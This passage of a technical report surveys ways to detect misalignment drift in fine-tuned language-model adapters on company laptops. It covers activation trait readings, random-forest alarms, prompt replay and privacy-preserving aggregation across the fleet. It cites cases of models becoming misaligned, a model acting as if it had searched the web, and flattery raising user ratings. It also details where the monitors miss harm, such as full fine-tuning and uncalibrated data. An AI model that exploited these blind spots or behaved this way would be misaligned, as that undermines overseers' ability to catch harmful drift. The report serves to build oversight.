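The method seems more promising for investigating one suspicious adapter. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public models, collected the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring conversations on each direction, and had a language model summarise what they had in common. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 summaries mentioned emoji, compared with one or two for each of the other models. They then gave the models 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

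An investigator could run public conversations through a laptop's model in the same way, without opening the user's files. Finding nothing would not rule out drift in the adapter, because the method can only find behaviour that the conversations bring out. It can also miss subjects in the training data. Between 1.7% and 3.7% of OLMo's training examples were political, but none of its summaries mentioned politics.

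Weights may eventually offer a more direct way to detect harm. Kaplan cites preliminary evidence from Fierro and Roger that emergent misalignment is detectable in the changed weights, but for now the better-tested methods use activations.

### How to find a trait direction

In Llama 3.1 8B, the activation for one token at one layer is a list of 4,096 numbers, which can be treated as a point in 4,096-dimensional space. Many researchers have found that traits such as harmlessness correspond roughly to directions in that space. Nghiem and colleagues find a trait's direction by making the unmodified model behave in opposite ways and comparing its activations.

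For harmlessness, they write five system prompts that tell the model to be safe and five that tell it to ignore safety. They combine each with 30 varied questions, such as whether to invest all one's savings in cryptocurrency. The model reads each combination without answering, and the software records the activation at the last token of the prompt, in one chosen layer. This yields 150 activations for each side. If h̄⁺ is the average for the safe prompts and h̄⁻ the average for the unsafe ones, the trait direction is

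d = (h̄⁺ − h̄⁻) / ‖h̄⁺ − h̄⁻‖

Dividing by the length of the difference gives d a length of 1, so d represents only the direction in which the two averages differ. To choose the layer, the researchers push the activations along candidate directions at several layers (steering) and look for a layer where the answers change strongly but stay coherent.

To measure drift, the model reads 115 neutral prompts on technical, ethical, emotional and everyday subjects, including a few that press it to agree with the user. The software averages the activations at the last token into h̄ and projects the average onto the direction:

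s = h̄ · d

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. Drift along the trait is the change in s from the unmodified model to the fine-tuned one.

Suppose activations had only two dimensions and averaged (5, 2) on the safe prompts and (2, 6) on the unsafe ones. The difference is (3, −4), which has length 5, so d = (0.6, −0.8). If the untouched copy's average activation on the neutral prompts is (10, 5), then s = 6 − 4 = 2. If fine-tuning moves that average to (9, 6), the new s is 5.4 − 4.8 = 0.6, so the model has moved 1.4 units towards the unsafe side. A different adapter that moves the average from (10, 5) to (14, 8) shifts the activations much further, by 5 units, but s is still 2. Movement at right angles to d doesn't change a trait reading, so the reading could in principle distinguish lost harmlessness from a new house style.

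### An alarm from seven numbers

Nghiem and colleagues measured seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, sycophancy, confidence and corrigibility (accepting correction). They found that a single direction accounted for 78.6% of the variation in how these traits drifted, and that it ran mainly towards less harmlessness and helpfulness. Distance along this direction isn't enough to identify a dangerous model, because two Llama versions that had moved equally far gave misaligned answers 4.0% and 29.2% of the time.

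They therefore fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the rate of misaligned answers from all seven numbers. They fitted a separate forest for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using LoRA runs on insecure code, a mixture with some harmful requests, bad medical advice and school maths. The alarm goes off when the predicted rate exceeds 6%.

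The test used 468 saved versions from 36 runs on three other datasets. The alarm missed 4 of the 217 dangerous versions (1.8%) and wrongly flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). All five false alarms occurred in runs that later crossed the threshold.

In 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm went off at or before the point where behaviour crossed the threshold. Only 4 of those 20 alarms were early, and the average lead was less than half a training step, so the alarm gives almost no advance warning. This doesn't matter much for the laptops, because the company would take one reading after each weekly run and needs to know only whether the finished adapter is safe to use.

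The researchers also checked whether the alarm simply detects any training. They fine-tuned each model on reckless stories about extreme sports, and separately on safety-conscious stories written for the same prompts. In Llama, the safe stories moved the seven readings 72% as far as the reckless ones, but the predicted misalignment was only 21% as high. The alarm wrongly flagged 0.9% of the safe versions and missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones. Four of the six misses came from Qwen, which had only eight dangerous versions.

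### The alarm needs examples of failure

These results depend heavily on what the calibration runs contain. Every dangerous version in the main test was trained on bad advice, either financial or a mixture of medical, legal and security advice. The calibration data already included bad medical advice. The third test dataset, which pairs number sequences with sinister associations, never made these models dangerous.

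When Nghiem and colleagues left the medical advice out of the calibration and tested on it instead, the alarm missed 85% of the dangerous Llama versions and all of the dangerous Qwen and Gemma ones. In a later check, they removed all the advice datasets from the calibration, and the alarm missed 68.0% of the dangerous versions from the advice runs. When they added the sports stories, it missed only 7.6%. The calibration seems to need some runs that go badly wrong, though not necessarily on the same subject as the runs being tested.

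The company would therefore have to create misbehaving models on purpose. Nghiem and colleagues used 12 calibration runs for each model, with 13 saved versions per run and 72 test questions per version, which makes 11,232 answers to grade. The company could do this centrally with public data, once for each base release. It would have to match the laptops' training recipe, because the calibration doesn't always carry over:

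| What changed after calibration | Result |
|---|---|
| Qwen with 14 billion parameters, using the smaller models' calibration | 100% of dangerous versions missed, or 16.4% after recalibration |
| Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters, using the smaller models' calibration | none missed, 7.4% false alarms |
| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 21.7% missed |
| Training that began from an already misaligned model | 100% missed, and recalibration did not give a reliable alarm |
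| Reworded prompts for finding the directions | 8.8% missed |

Under full fine-tuning, the size of the shift levelled off within 10 steps, compared with about 60 for LoRA, so it no longer indicated how far the misalignment had progressed. The laptops use LoRA, but a much higher learning rate might also make the shift level off sooner.

Harmless drift also builds up when a laptop continues training the same adapter every week, and this can cause false alarms. During a 626-step run on ordinary instructions, an alarm based only on distance along the common line flagged about 69% of the checkpoints, none of which was dangerous. Accounting for the number of training steps and adding a long harmless run to the calibration removed nearly all of these false alarms. Combining all seven readings with the step count was less reliable, and one variant flagged 95% of the harmless Llama checkpoints. If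 a laptop has been training one adapter for 30 weeks, the company needs calibration runs of similar length.

The random forest also predicts only one kind of harm, misaligned answers to open questions, and the score leaves out refusals. On the laptops, a loss of refusals is probably the more common fault. The alarm agreed with a separate 140-question safety score on 96.4% of versions, which is encouraging, but most of those questions concern other traits. The company could instead fit the forest to refusal rates from its own controls, but it would then have to validate the forest again.

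### Harmless training moves the readings too

Kaplan used the published code to measure the same seven traits in his own fine-tuned models, with reasoning switched off. He had trained them on medical advice with a varying share of harmful answers. The table gives the measurements for Qwen3.5-9B as a percentage of the shift from the model trained only on correct advice to the one trained only on harmful advice.

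| Harmful share of training answers | Power-seeking | Harmlessness | Corrigibility | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 54% | 18% | 13% |
| 50% | 49% | 81% | 37% | 35% |
| 75% | 71% | 101% | 56% | 58% |
| 90% | 94% | 96% | 88% | 93% |
| Difference between two training seeds | 16% | 2% | 21% | 22% |

The readings rise steadily, and at a harmful share of 75% they show a change that the model's answers did not show when it reasoned first. Kaplan takes the readings on the prompt, before any reasoning, so they are a better guide to the model's direct answers than to its answers after reasoning.

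However, correct advice alone had moved Qwen's power-seeking reading about twice as far as harmful content moved it afterwards, without making the model's answers more self-interested. Harmful content added 43 thousandths of the typical activation length, so correct advice must have added roughly 86. Measured from the unmodified model, the reading would be about 86 for the harmless version, 95 for the version with 25% harmful answers, and 129 for the fully harmful one. An administrator who took the trait's name literally would conclude that the models on every laptop had started to seek power, including those trained only on correct advice.

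This doesn't contradict the low error rates that Nghiem and colleagues report, because their random forest learned how the seven readings move together in both harmful and harmless runs. They warn against treating the traits as separate measurements of what their names suggest. Their adapters were also smaller and saw 1,000 examples instead of Kaplan's 6,000, which may have limited the shift in harmless runs. For the laptops, a single trait reading is meaningful only when compared with the same reading from matched benign controls.

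Variation between seeds limits the precision further. Two runs on the same data differed by about 20% of the full shift on some traits, while choosing different test prompts changed the readings by only 1% to 3%. An error bar that allows only for the choice of prompts is therefore far too narrow. For power-seeking, the two runs were 6.8 thousandths apart. If that is the standard error of a comparison between one laptop and one control, the minimum detectable drift is 2.8 × 6.8, or about 19 thousandths. This is close to the shift that Kaplan measured when half the training answers were harmful. Averaging many controls would lower the minimum to roughly 13 thousandths. These are crude estimates from a single pair of runs, and combining several traits may make smaller drift detectable.

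Harmlessness looks like the best early signal in the table. At the lowest dose shown, it had moved 54% of the way to its full shift, and results barely differed between seeds. Kaplan is more cautious about harmlessness because its full shift is the smallest of the seven, which makes its percentages the noisiest.

### Persona vectors and other comparisons of activations

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are trait directions computed from the model's activations on its own writing. Nghiem and colleagues rebuilt the "evil" vector from the published prompts. They had each model write 1,000 pairs of evil and helpful answers, discarded those that were incoherent or didn't show the trait, and averaged the activations over the words of the answers instead of using the activations at the last token of the prompt. They then compared the vector with several other measures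 of activation change on the same 468 versions.

| What the alarm used | Dangerous versions missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| "Evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| The seven main directions of change in the calibration runs | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Total size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Features found by a sparse autoencoder | 31.8% | 19.9% |

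A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to represent each activation as a combination of a few recurring features. The researchers trained theirs quickly on little data, so such features could probably perform better than the last row shows.

The persona vector detects harm well but would wrongly flag about 500 of 2,000 laptops with harmless models (25%). However, Nghiem and colleagues tested it on only 20 prompts, and it competes with their own method. Using a different statistical model on the same vector reduced false alarms to 8.4% but missed 14.7% of harmful cases. The choice of statistical model matters just as much for the seven traits. When a simple linear model replaced the random forest, they missed 16.6% of harmful cases and produced 21.1% false alarms.

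The total size of the change has the same weakness as the norm of the weights, and its reliability varies from model to model. Zhong and Raghunathan tried a similar measure for finding backdoor phrases in five models. At a 2% false-alarm rate, it detected 97% and 96% of the phrases in two models, but only 52%, 20% and 12% in the other three.

Kaplan cites two more recent studies. Galichin and colleagues found that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses its existing features and rarely creates new ones. This would help explain why directions taken from the original model still work after fine-tuning. Parekh's CANARY reads activations for signs of harmful training data. According to Parekh, the model's answers look normal when less than 7.5% of the data is harmful, so a reliable way to detect such data from activations would be valuable for laptops with only a few bad files. But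 Kaplan points out that none of these internal methods comes with a null test, so it isn't clear how often they would give false alarms.

### Would this work on a 4-bit laptop?

Trait readings suit the laptops well in most respects. The 115 prompts require no generated text, so a laptop could probably finish them in minutes, whereas the behavioural batteries require the model to generate 158,000 tokens of answers. The seven directions, each made up of 4,096 16-bit numbers, take up 57 kilobytes. The laptop would send back seven numbers and no text. However, it needs a runtime that gives access to the activations in the middle of the model, which rules out built-in models that return only text.

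At a false-alarm rate of 2%, 2,000 laptops with harmless adapters would produce about 40 alarms a week. If ten other laptops had dangerous adapters, the company would have about 50 alarms to check, four-fifths of them false. That many false alarms is acceptable if an alarm only triggers a longer behavioural test, as Nghiem and colleagues intend, but an alarm alone would be a poor reason to withdraw someone's adapter.

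Neither Nghiem and colleagues nor Kaplan reports a test on a quantised model. If the fine-tuning is kept in a separate adapter, the untouched copy and the fine-tuned model share the same rounded weights, so much of the rounding error should cancel when the laptop subtracts one reading from the other. The threshold is a bigger concern, because rounding could shift the readings as much as rewording the prompts for the directions did. That rewording hardly changed how well the readings ranked safe and dangerous versions, but it moved the values enough to raise the share of dangerous versions missed from 1.8% to 8.8%.

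The company should therefore find the directions and calibrate the alarm on the 4-bit file that the laptops use. It can also measure the effect of rounding by attaching about 20 control adapters to both the 16-bit and the 4-bit model and comparing the seven readings. If rounding moves the power-seeking reading by much less than the 7 thousandths between Kaplan's two seeds, rounding isn't the main source of error.

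## Can drift be detected from ordinary use?

Test prompts and trait readings depend on prompts that someone wrote in advance. Passive monitoring instead uses the requests employees make anyway and the answers they get. It needs little extra computation and covers the work people actually do. A laptop in the example provides about 75 prompts and answers a week, and nobody has marked which answers were good.

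### Statistics for live data

The population stability index (PSI) compares how often items fall into a fixed set of categories, or bins, in two periods. If bin i held a share pᵢ of the items before and holds qᵢ now,

PSI = Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

The population stability index (PSI) is the sum of the KL divergences between two distributions, taken in both directions. Suppose 30% of a health adviser's prompts concern medicine and 70% concern office work, and a month later the shares are 10% and 90%. The PSI is 0.22 + 0.05 = 0.27. By a convention from credit scoring, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large change.

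PSI needs sensibly chosen bins, none of them empty, and plenty of data. With ten bins, 1,000 earlier prompts and 75 new ones, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.13. An ordinary user's PSI would therefore often exceed the lower limit even if their use of the model hadn't changed.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no bins, but it works on a single number per item, such as the length of an answer. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For example, 40% of last week's answers and 58% of this week's might have fewer than 100 words. If the gap is smaller at every other length, the statistic is 0.18. With 75 answers in each week, it has to reach about 0.22 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test would miss this change.

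### Distances between embeddings

To compare the meanings of texts with either statistic, software first turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. MMD can compare two sets of embeddings. Gupta and colleagues use a histogram instead. They group the baseline embeddings into clusters, assign each new text to the nearest cluster and compare each cluster's share of the baseline and new texts. On newsgroup posts, reviews and online comments, adding clusters beyond six to ten did little to improve sensitivity. With ten clusters, a week's prompts from one laptop would average only about eight texts per cluster, so fewer clusters or a longer period would be safer.

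DriftLens, a method for text, image and audio classifiers, treats the embeddings as a cloud with an average μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes the cloud's spread. Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2024), in *DriftLens*, measure the distance between the baseline cloud and a window of new inputs with the Fréchet score:

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2√(Σ₁Σ₂))

The first term measures how far the average has moved, and the second measures how much the spread has changed. Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. In one dimension, if the average moves from 0 to 3 and the standard deviation grows from 1 to 2, the score is 9 + 1 = 10. To set the threshold, the software draws many windows from data without drift and records the largest score.

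In one demonstration, a classifier trained to sort news into world affairs, business and sport was then given science articles to simulate drift. The detector used 60,000 texts as its baseline and another 5,700 to set the threshold. *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection From Deep Learning Representations in Real-Time* (Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger evaluation, covering 17 combinations of data and classifier. DriftLens detected drift better than earlier methods in 15 of them, took at most 0.2 seconds, and ran at least five times faster than the other detectors.

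A laptop has far less data. Estimating a full covariance matrix for embeddings of 4,096 numbers requires at least that many independent prompts, which would take about 55 weeks to collect at 75 prompts a week. DriftLens helps by reducing the number of dimensions first, but nobody seems to have tested it on a chat model with so few prompts.

DriftLens takes its embeddings from the classifier it monitors, whose weights stay fixed. If a laptop took embeddings from its fine-tuned model, each new adapter would shift them even for identical prompts. The laptop should therefore compute embeddings with the adapter off.

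### A detector for very small devices

*Disentangled Latent Space-based Drift Detection for Efficient Model Monitoring in Edge MLOps* (Luys and Verbeke, 2025) describes a detector designed at KU Leuven for devices with much less memory than a laptop. A small network reads a motor's vibrations, compresses each reading to a few numbers, such as two, and classifies the motor's bearing as sound, damaged or misaligned. The device stores the average and spread of these numbers for each class and flags readings that fall too far from the average of their class. It also updates each average and compares it with the original to catch slow changes. It raises an alarm based on how many of the last 10 or 13 readings were flagged, so that a single odd reading doesn't count as drift.

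Luys and Verbeke changed the motor's speed three times. Their method detected all three changes, while an established detector called D3 detected two, and neither gave a false alarm. This difference is less impressive than it looks, because the data ended while D3 was still adapting to the second change. The new method's peak memory use averaged 224 kilobytes, and it ran 23 times faster than D3.

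The experiment ran on a laptop, but it used vibrations from one motor, which are weak evidence about language. The company's main problem is a lack of prompts, which a more efficient detector can't make up for. Memory is less of a problem because the company's laptops already hold a model of nearly 5 gigabytes.

### When the questions change but the model doesn't

Methods like these also detect the wrong kind of drift for the company's purpose. As Greco and colleagues acknowledge, a detector without correct labels can only look for changes in the inputs. The company could monitor the model's answers too, but these depend on the questions. Suppose the health adviser's model refuses 20% of medical questions and 2% of office questions:

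| | Medical share | Refuses medical | Refuses office | Refuses overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 30% | 20% | 2% | 7.4% |
| February, same model | 10% | 20% | 2% | 3.8% |
| March, after more fine-tuning | 30% | 8% | 2% | 3.8% |

Between January and February, the overall refusal rate falls by almost half although the model is unchanged. In March, the model refuses medical questions less than half as often as before, but the overall rate stays the same because the adviser is asking more of them again. A monitor that tracked only the overall rate would raise an alarm in February and miss the change in the model in March.

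The company can separate the two effects if it knows the share w and the refusal rate r for each kind of question, with w′ and r′ for the later period:

change in overall rate = Σ (w′ − w)r + Σ w′(r′ − r)

The first sum is the effect of different questions, and the second is the effect of a different model. From January to February, the question effect is −3.6 points and the model effect is 0. From February to March, the question effect is +3.6 points and the model effect is −3.6.

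*Performance Drift Detection in Machine Learning as a Service* (2026) uses the term "pseudo drift" for a change in inputs that doesn't mean the service has got worse. The right response to a change depends on its cause. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the example of a shift that could come from a new population of users, which may call for retraining, or from damaged data, which may call for repairing a table.

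Rates of misbehaviour in live use also vary a good deal. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. The rate of a typical kind varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next. OpenAI also updated system prompts during those periods, so changes in what users asked explain only part of the variation.

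To separate the effects, the company has to sort prompts by kind. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard et al., 2026) describes how Microsoft does this for its office software. A language model labels each request with attributes such as purpose, subject and tone, and simple software adds others such as length. Only these 21 labels leave the protected system. A laptop's untouched copy of the model could do the labelling, though that is an extrapolation from a central service.

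However, sorting doesn't solve the shortage of data. In February, the adviser asks seven or eight medical questions a week, so even a refusal rate of 20% means only one or two refusals a week. An adviser may also stop asking medical questions if the model keeps refusing them, in which case what looks like input drift is partly a result of the model's behaviour.

### Replaying the user's own prompts

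The company can remove the effect of changing questions by giving both models the same ones. The laptop keeps a sample of its user's prompts and, after each weekly run, answers them once with the adapter off and once with it on. Suppose it replays 600 prompts from the past eight weeks, 180 of them medical. At the refusal rates in the table, the untouched copy would refuse about 44 and the March model about 23. Replay also allows each new adapter to be tested on months of old prompts instead of only the 75 or so from a week of live use.

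The closest large-scale test is the ChatGPT study, in which Williams and colleagues cut off about 1.3 million real conversations after a user's message and had a newer model write the next answer. They used these answers to estimate how often the newer model would misbehave in use. When a rate of misbehaviour went on to change by a factor of at least 1.5, the estimates predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Overall, the estimated rates were no more accurate than assuming no change, partly because many rates hardly changed.

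The largest error was in predicting how often a model would use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from GPT-5.4 through GPT-5.4 itself as a null test. Much of the error remained, so it came mainly from differences between the replay software and the live service. The laptop should therefore generate both answers afresh under the same settings instead of reusing the answer the user originally saw.

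Real prompts also look less like tests. An AI detector classified at least 98.9% of conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations, and the rate for replayed conversations was much closer to that for real ones. Real prompts may also be more representative. Levit and colleagues compared a hand-written set of Excel tasks with real use, and the set scored 0.28 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. On a set that matched real use much better, an AI judge's average accuracy score was 3.71 out of 5, down from 4.29 on the hand-written set.

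Williams and colleagues compared rates, but the laptop can compare the two models' answers in pairs. *DART* (2026) does this in two steps. A small classifier scores both models' answers for toxicity, and a language model then examines the pairs in which the later answer scored worse. This confirmed 435 cases in which the answer got worse, or 26.8% of the test set. To find the net change, the company would also have to count the answers that improved, which this method doesn't look for.

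The choice of reference still matters. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) describes a design with two stages. A server first trains an adapter on many users' data and merges it into the model, and the phone then trains a personal adapter on top. Turning off the personal adapter would show what the user's data changed but not what the first stage changed, so the company would have to test that stage centrally.

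If the model uses tools, its answers also depend on files and search results that may have changed since the old model ran. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes recording the old model's tool results and feeding them to the new model, then checking whether it reaches the same conclusion. This stops working if the new model makes a request that the old one never made, because there is no recorded result to give it.

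### The cost of replay

At 52 tokens a second and 200 tokens per answer, 600 prompts take about 39 minutes per model, or 77 minutes for both. The laptop can save the untouched copy's answers, so later weeks take about 39 minutes for the new adapter and 5 for the untouched copy to answer 75 new prompts. Prompts with long attachments take longer. The job can run overnight, when it won't slow down the user's own requests as answering each one twice during the day would.

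Storage is a smaller problem. Six hundred prompts of 2,000 tokens each take up about 5 megabytes. Only a laptop with a merged adapter needs a second model file, which takes up nearly 5 gigabytes.

Privacy is a harder problem, because the archive holds exactly the questions that a local model was supposed to keep private. *Heirloom* (2026), which presents a system for moving a phone's personal adapter to a new base model, similarly objects that storing users' labels for later training conflicts with the principle of keeping no more personal data than necessary. The laptop could encrypt the archive, keep prompts out of the training folders and delete them after eight weeks.

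If a user doesn't want any prompts stored, public prompts can be used instead, but the predictions are less accurate. Williams and colleagues repeated their predictions with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations.

### What replay misses

Replay covers only what the user has already asked. If one request in a thousand is harmful, as in the earlier example, there is a 55% chance that 600 prompts contain none. Most employees probably never make such a request, so replaying their archives would not reveal a loss of refusals, however long the archives were. Williams and colleagues point out that even a million conversations are unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs once in ten million.

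An archive also can't represent next month's work or the requests of a colleague who borrows the laptop. Replaying it shows how fine-tuning has affected daily work, but the company still needs written test prompts for rare and dangerous requests.

Replay can also understate a change in long conversations, because the untouched copy may imitate the style of the fine-tuned model's earlier answers. Replaying mostly the first message of each conversation would largely avoid this, but would reveal little about how the model behaves after twenty exchanges.

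### Edits, retries and complaints

Users often react to answers, and a laptop could track some of these reactions without storing any text: how much of a draft the user rewrites, how often they repeat a question, and how often they click thumbs-down.

All of these depend on the task as well as the model. In 5,293 rated conversations, Levit and colleagues found that prompts expressing frustration got a thumbs-down 93% of the time. Requests for summaries got a thumbs-up 51% of the time, compared with 27% overall. (Levit and colleagues give the overall figure as 70.5% elsewhere in the paper, so they may have swapped two datasets.) An employee who starts asking for more summaries would therefore raise the laptop's ratings even if the model hadn't changed.

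Edits and retries probably have the same problem. People edit a letter to a client more carefully than a note to themselves, and they may retry just to see another version. A fall in edits could mean that the drafts have improved or that the user has stopped checking them. The GPT-4o episode showed that a fault such as flattery can even raise ratings if users like it.

The counts from one laptop are also small. If a user normally retries six of 75 requests a week, chance alone produces nine or more retries in about 15% of weeks and twelve or more in about 2%. Even an alarm set at twelve retries would therefore produce about 40 false alarms a week across 2,000 laptops.

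Complaints usually arrive late. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) claims that when GPT-4's behaviour changed in March 2023, developers' forum posts revealed it after about 168 hours. That is exactly a week, so it is probably a rough estimate, but in that time a new adapter would already have replaced the faulty one on the laptops.

These reactions are more useful for choosing which prompts to examine. When a user retries a request or rewrites most of an answer, the laptop can replay that prompt to check whether the untouched copy does better. Such prompts shouldn't count towards the estimate of drift, which should come from a random sample. The laptop picked them because the fine-tuned model answered badly, so the untouched copy would tend to look better on them even if the two models were equally good.

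## How can results from many devices be combined without collecting conversations?

A single laptop produces too few retries, edits or test answers to reveal a small change in behaviour, but combining results from 2,000 laptops can. Suppose each laptop answers the same 200 test prompts after its weekly run, scores the answers itself and sends the company one number, such as 178 refusals. The company then has results from 400,000 answers a week without any prompt or answer leaving a laptop. If a faulty training recipe lowered refusals on every laptop by one percentage point, the drop would be clear in the average.

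Results can be combined through federated analytics, which Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025), in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, describe as analysing data that stays on users' devices, so that engineers see only combined results. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* lists "Is the model drifting?" among the questions it can help answer. Its example is a translation model that handles new slang poorly, which is input drift, but the same method can also combine test scores.

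*Federated Analytics in Practice* (Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues, 2024) describes the system at Meta. An analyst writes a query in two parts. One part runs on each device and turns its data into a small histogram, which is a count for each of several categories. The other part specifies how the server adds up the histograms. On the laptops, the categories could be 5-point ranges of refusal rate, and each laptop would put a 1 in the category for its own rate.

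Meta tested the system on nearly 100 million Android phones, which checked in at random times. About 85% of the data had arrived after 16 hours, 90% after 24 hours and over 96% after four days. At those rates, the company would have most of its data within a day, but the last reports would arrive more than halfway through the weekly adapter's life. *Device-centric Federated Analytics At Ease* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) describes a system closer to the company's size, which ran analysts' code on the phones of 1,642 volunteers and required the results to be aggregated before anyone saw them. Neither project measured drift in a language model.

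### Adding up scores that nobody can read

Even a score sent without any conversation text reveals something about one employee. Secure aggregation lets a server add up the scores without access to any individual score.

One version uses two servers. A laptop that has raised an alarm reports the number 1 by picking a random number, say 640, and sending 640 to the first server and −639 to the second. Neither number reveals the report on its own. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps round at a fixed limit, so that the size of each number reveals nothing either. Each server adds up the numbers it receives from all the laptops. Adding the two totals cancels the random parts and leaves the number of alarms. Srinivas and colleagues mention that Mozilla and Apple use two-server designs. The protection fails if the servers pool the individual numbers they receive, so the company's IT department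 shouldn't run both.

Meta instead uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that the machine's operator can't read. Each device checks which program is running there before sending anything. The program adds the device's histogram to the total, discards the original and publishes the total once enough devices have reported. To protect individuals, it also deletes any category with too few devices. If the minimum is 20 and seven laptops refuse only 40% to 45% of harmful requests, the published histogram omits those seven. The rule therefore removes the rarest and worst results unless the company uses broader categories, such as "below 60%".

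*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a Google system that runs a language model inside the sealed environment. The model reads users' data, and only noisy totals come out. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) presents the system as a way to study generative features on people's devices. The company could use a judge model in the same way to score test answers from the laptops that are too sensitive to send to an ordinary server. But it might have to use a smaller judge than it would like. Slides that USENIX published in 2026 describe the production version as running a 4-billion-parameter model on ordinary processors, with up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch, and list models above 20 billion parameters as a significant challenge. The answers would also leave the laptop, though only in encrypted form.

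### Adding noise to each answer

A total can still give someone away. If the count of alarms drops from 41 to 40 when one employee's laptop goes offline, anyone who knows that nothing else has changed can work out that this laptop had raised an alarm. Differential privacy limits such inferences by adding randomness. A procedure M satisfies it if, for any two sets of data X and X′ that differ in one person's contribution, and for any result O,

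Pr[M(X) = O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X′) = O] + δ

The smaller ε is, the less any result depends on one person. At ε = 1, changing one laptop's contribution can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the tiny allowance δ.

In local differential privacy, each device adds its own noise before it sends anything, so nobody has to trust the server. For a yes-or-no alarm, the simplest method is randomised response, which researchers first used in surveys. The laptop reports the truth with probability

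p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and the opposite otherwise. At ε = 1, p is 0.73. If a share π of the laptops have raised an alarm, the expected share of "yes" reports is

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

and the company can solve this for π. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 laptops, or 5%, have alarms. About 73 of those send "yes", and so do about 511 of the other 1,900. The company receives 584, or 29.2%, and calculates (0.292 − 0.269) / 0.462 = 5%.

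The estimate is right on average but much less precise. Without noise, each laptop in a random sample adds π(1 − π) = 0.0475 to the variance. With noise, it adds λ(1 − λ)/(2p − 1)² = 0.97, so the company needs about 20 times as many laptops for the same precision. Its 2,000 noisy reports give about the same precision as 98 reports without noise, and the 95% interval around 5% runs from 0.7% to 9.3%.

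A "yes" from any one laptop has only a one in eight chance of being a real alarm (73 out of 584). This protects the employee, but the company can't act on the report. The protection weakens if the laptop draws fresh noise every week. Over ten weeks, a laptop with a lasting fault would send "yes" about seven times and a healthy one about three times. In the worst case the values of ε add up, so ten reports at ε = 1 amount to ε = 10. Srinivas and colleagues count the privacy loss of each query separately and leave stricter accounting for later.

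Adding noise once, to the total, causes much less error. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, the textbook formula for Gaussian noise gives a standard deviation of about 6 laptops in the count of alarms, compared with 43 for randomised response. Srinivas and colleagues found a similar gap in practice at those settings. In a histogram of network response times, local noise caused about ten times as much error as the alternatives, while central noise made almost no difference. With nearly 100 million phones, even the local version was accurate to about 2 percentage points. A company with 2,000 laptops has too few devices for local noise to average out as well, so secure aggregation with central noise suits it much better, provided employees accept the hardware or second server it depends on.

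### Two thousand tests at once

If no laptop has drifted and the company tests all 2,000 at the 5% level, it should expect about 100 false alarms. Suppose instead that 20 have drifted and the test detects 80% of drifted laptops. On average, it finds 16 of them and wrongly flags 99 of the other 1,980, so only 16 of 115 alarms, or 14%, are real.

The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of tests. The company then flags a laptop only if its p-value is below 0.000025, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across the fleet to at most 5%. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of alarms that are false to q, a level the company chooses. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most k × q/2,000, and flags the laptops with the k smallest p-values. The table shows each rule's approximate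 average results for the 20 drifted laptops.

| Rule | Drifted laptops found | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% level for each laptop | 16 | 99 | 14% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, q = 50% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, q = 10% | 4 | fewer than 1 | 90% |
| Bonferroni | 2 | fewer than 1 | 97% |

With the strictest rule, nearly every alarm is real, but the company misses 18 of the 20 drifted laptops. If an alarm only starts a longer test overnight, ten false alarms do little harm, so the rule in the second row seems the best of the four.

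None of this requires names. The server can work out the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold from a sufficiently fine histogram of p-values and send it to every laptop. Each laptop then compares its own p-value with the threshold.

The company may also want to know whether any laptops in the fleet have drifted. The total number of alarms is a poor guide, because 20 drifted laptops raise it only from 100 to 115, and chance moves it by about 10 from week to week. Counting only p-values below 0.001 works better, because chance produces about two of those and 20 drifted laptops would raise the count to about eight. But the central noise described above, with its standard deviation of 6, could easily hide that difference, even though it barely affects an estimate of widespread drift.

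### Testing again every week

A healthy laptop that takes a test at the 5% level every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The correction for repeated tests works in the same way as the one for many laptops. Jagtani, Ropinski and Kasneci, in *Explainable Federated Learning*, set their alarm threshold at

Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.05/M)

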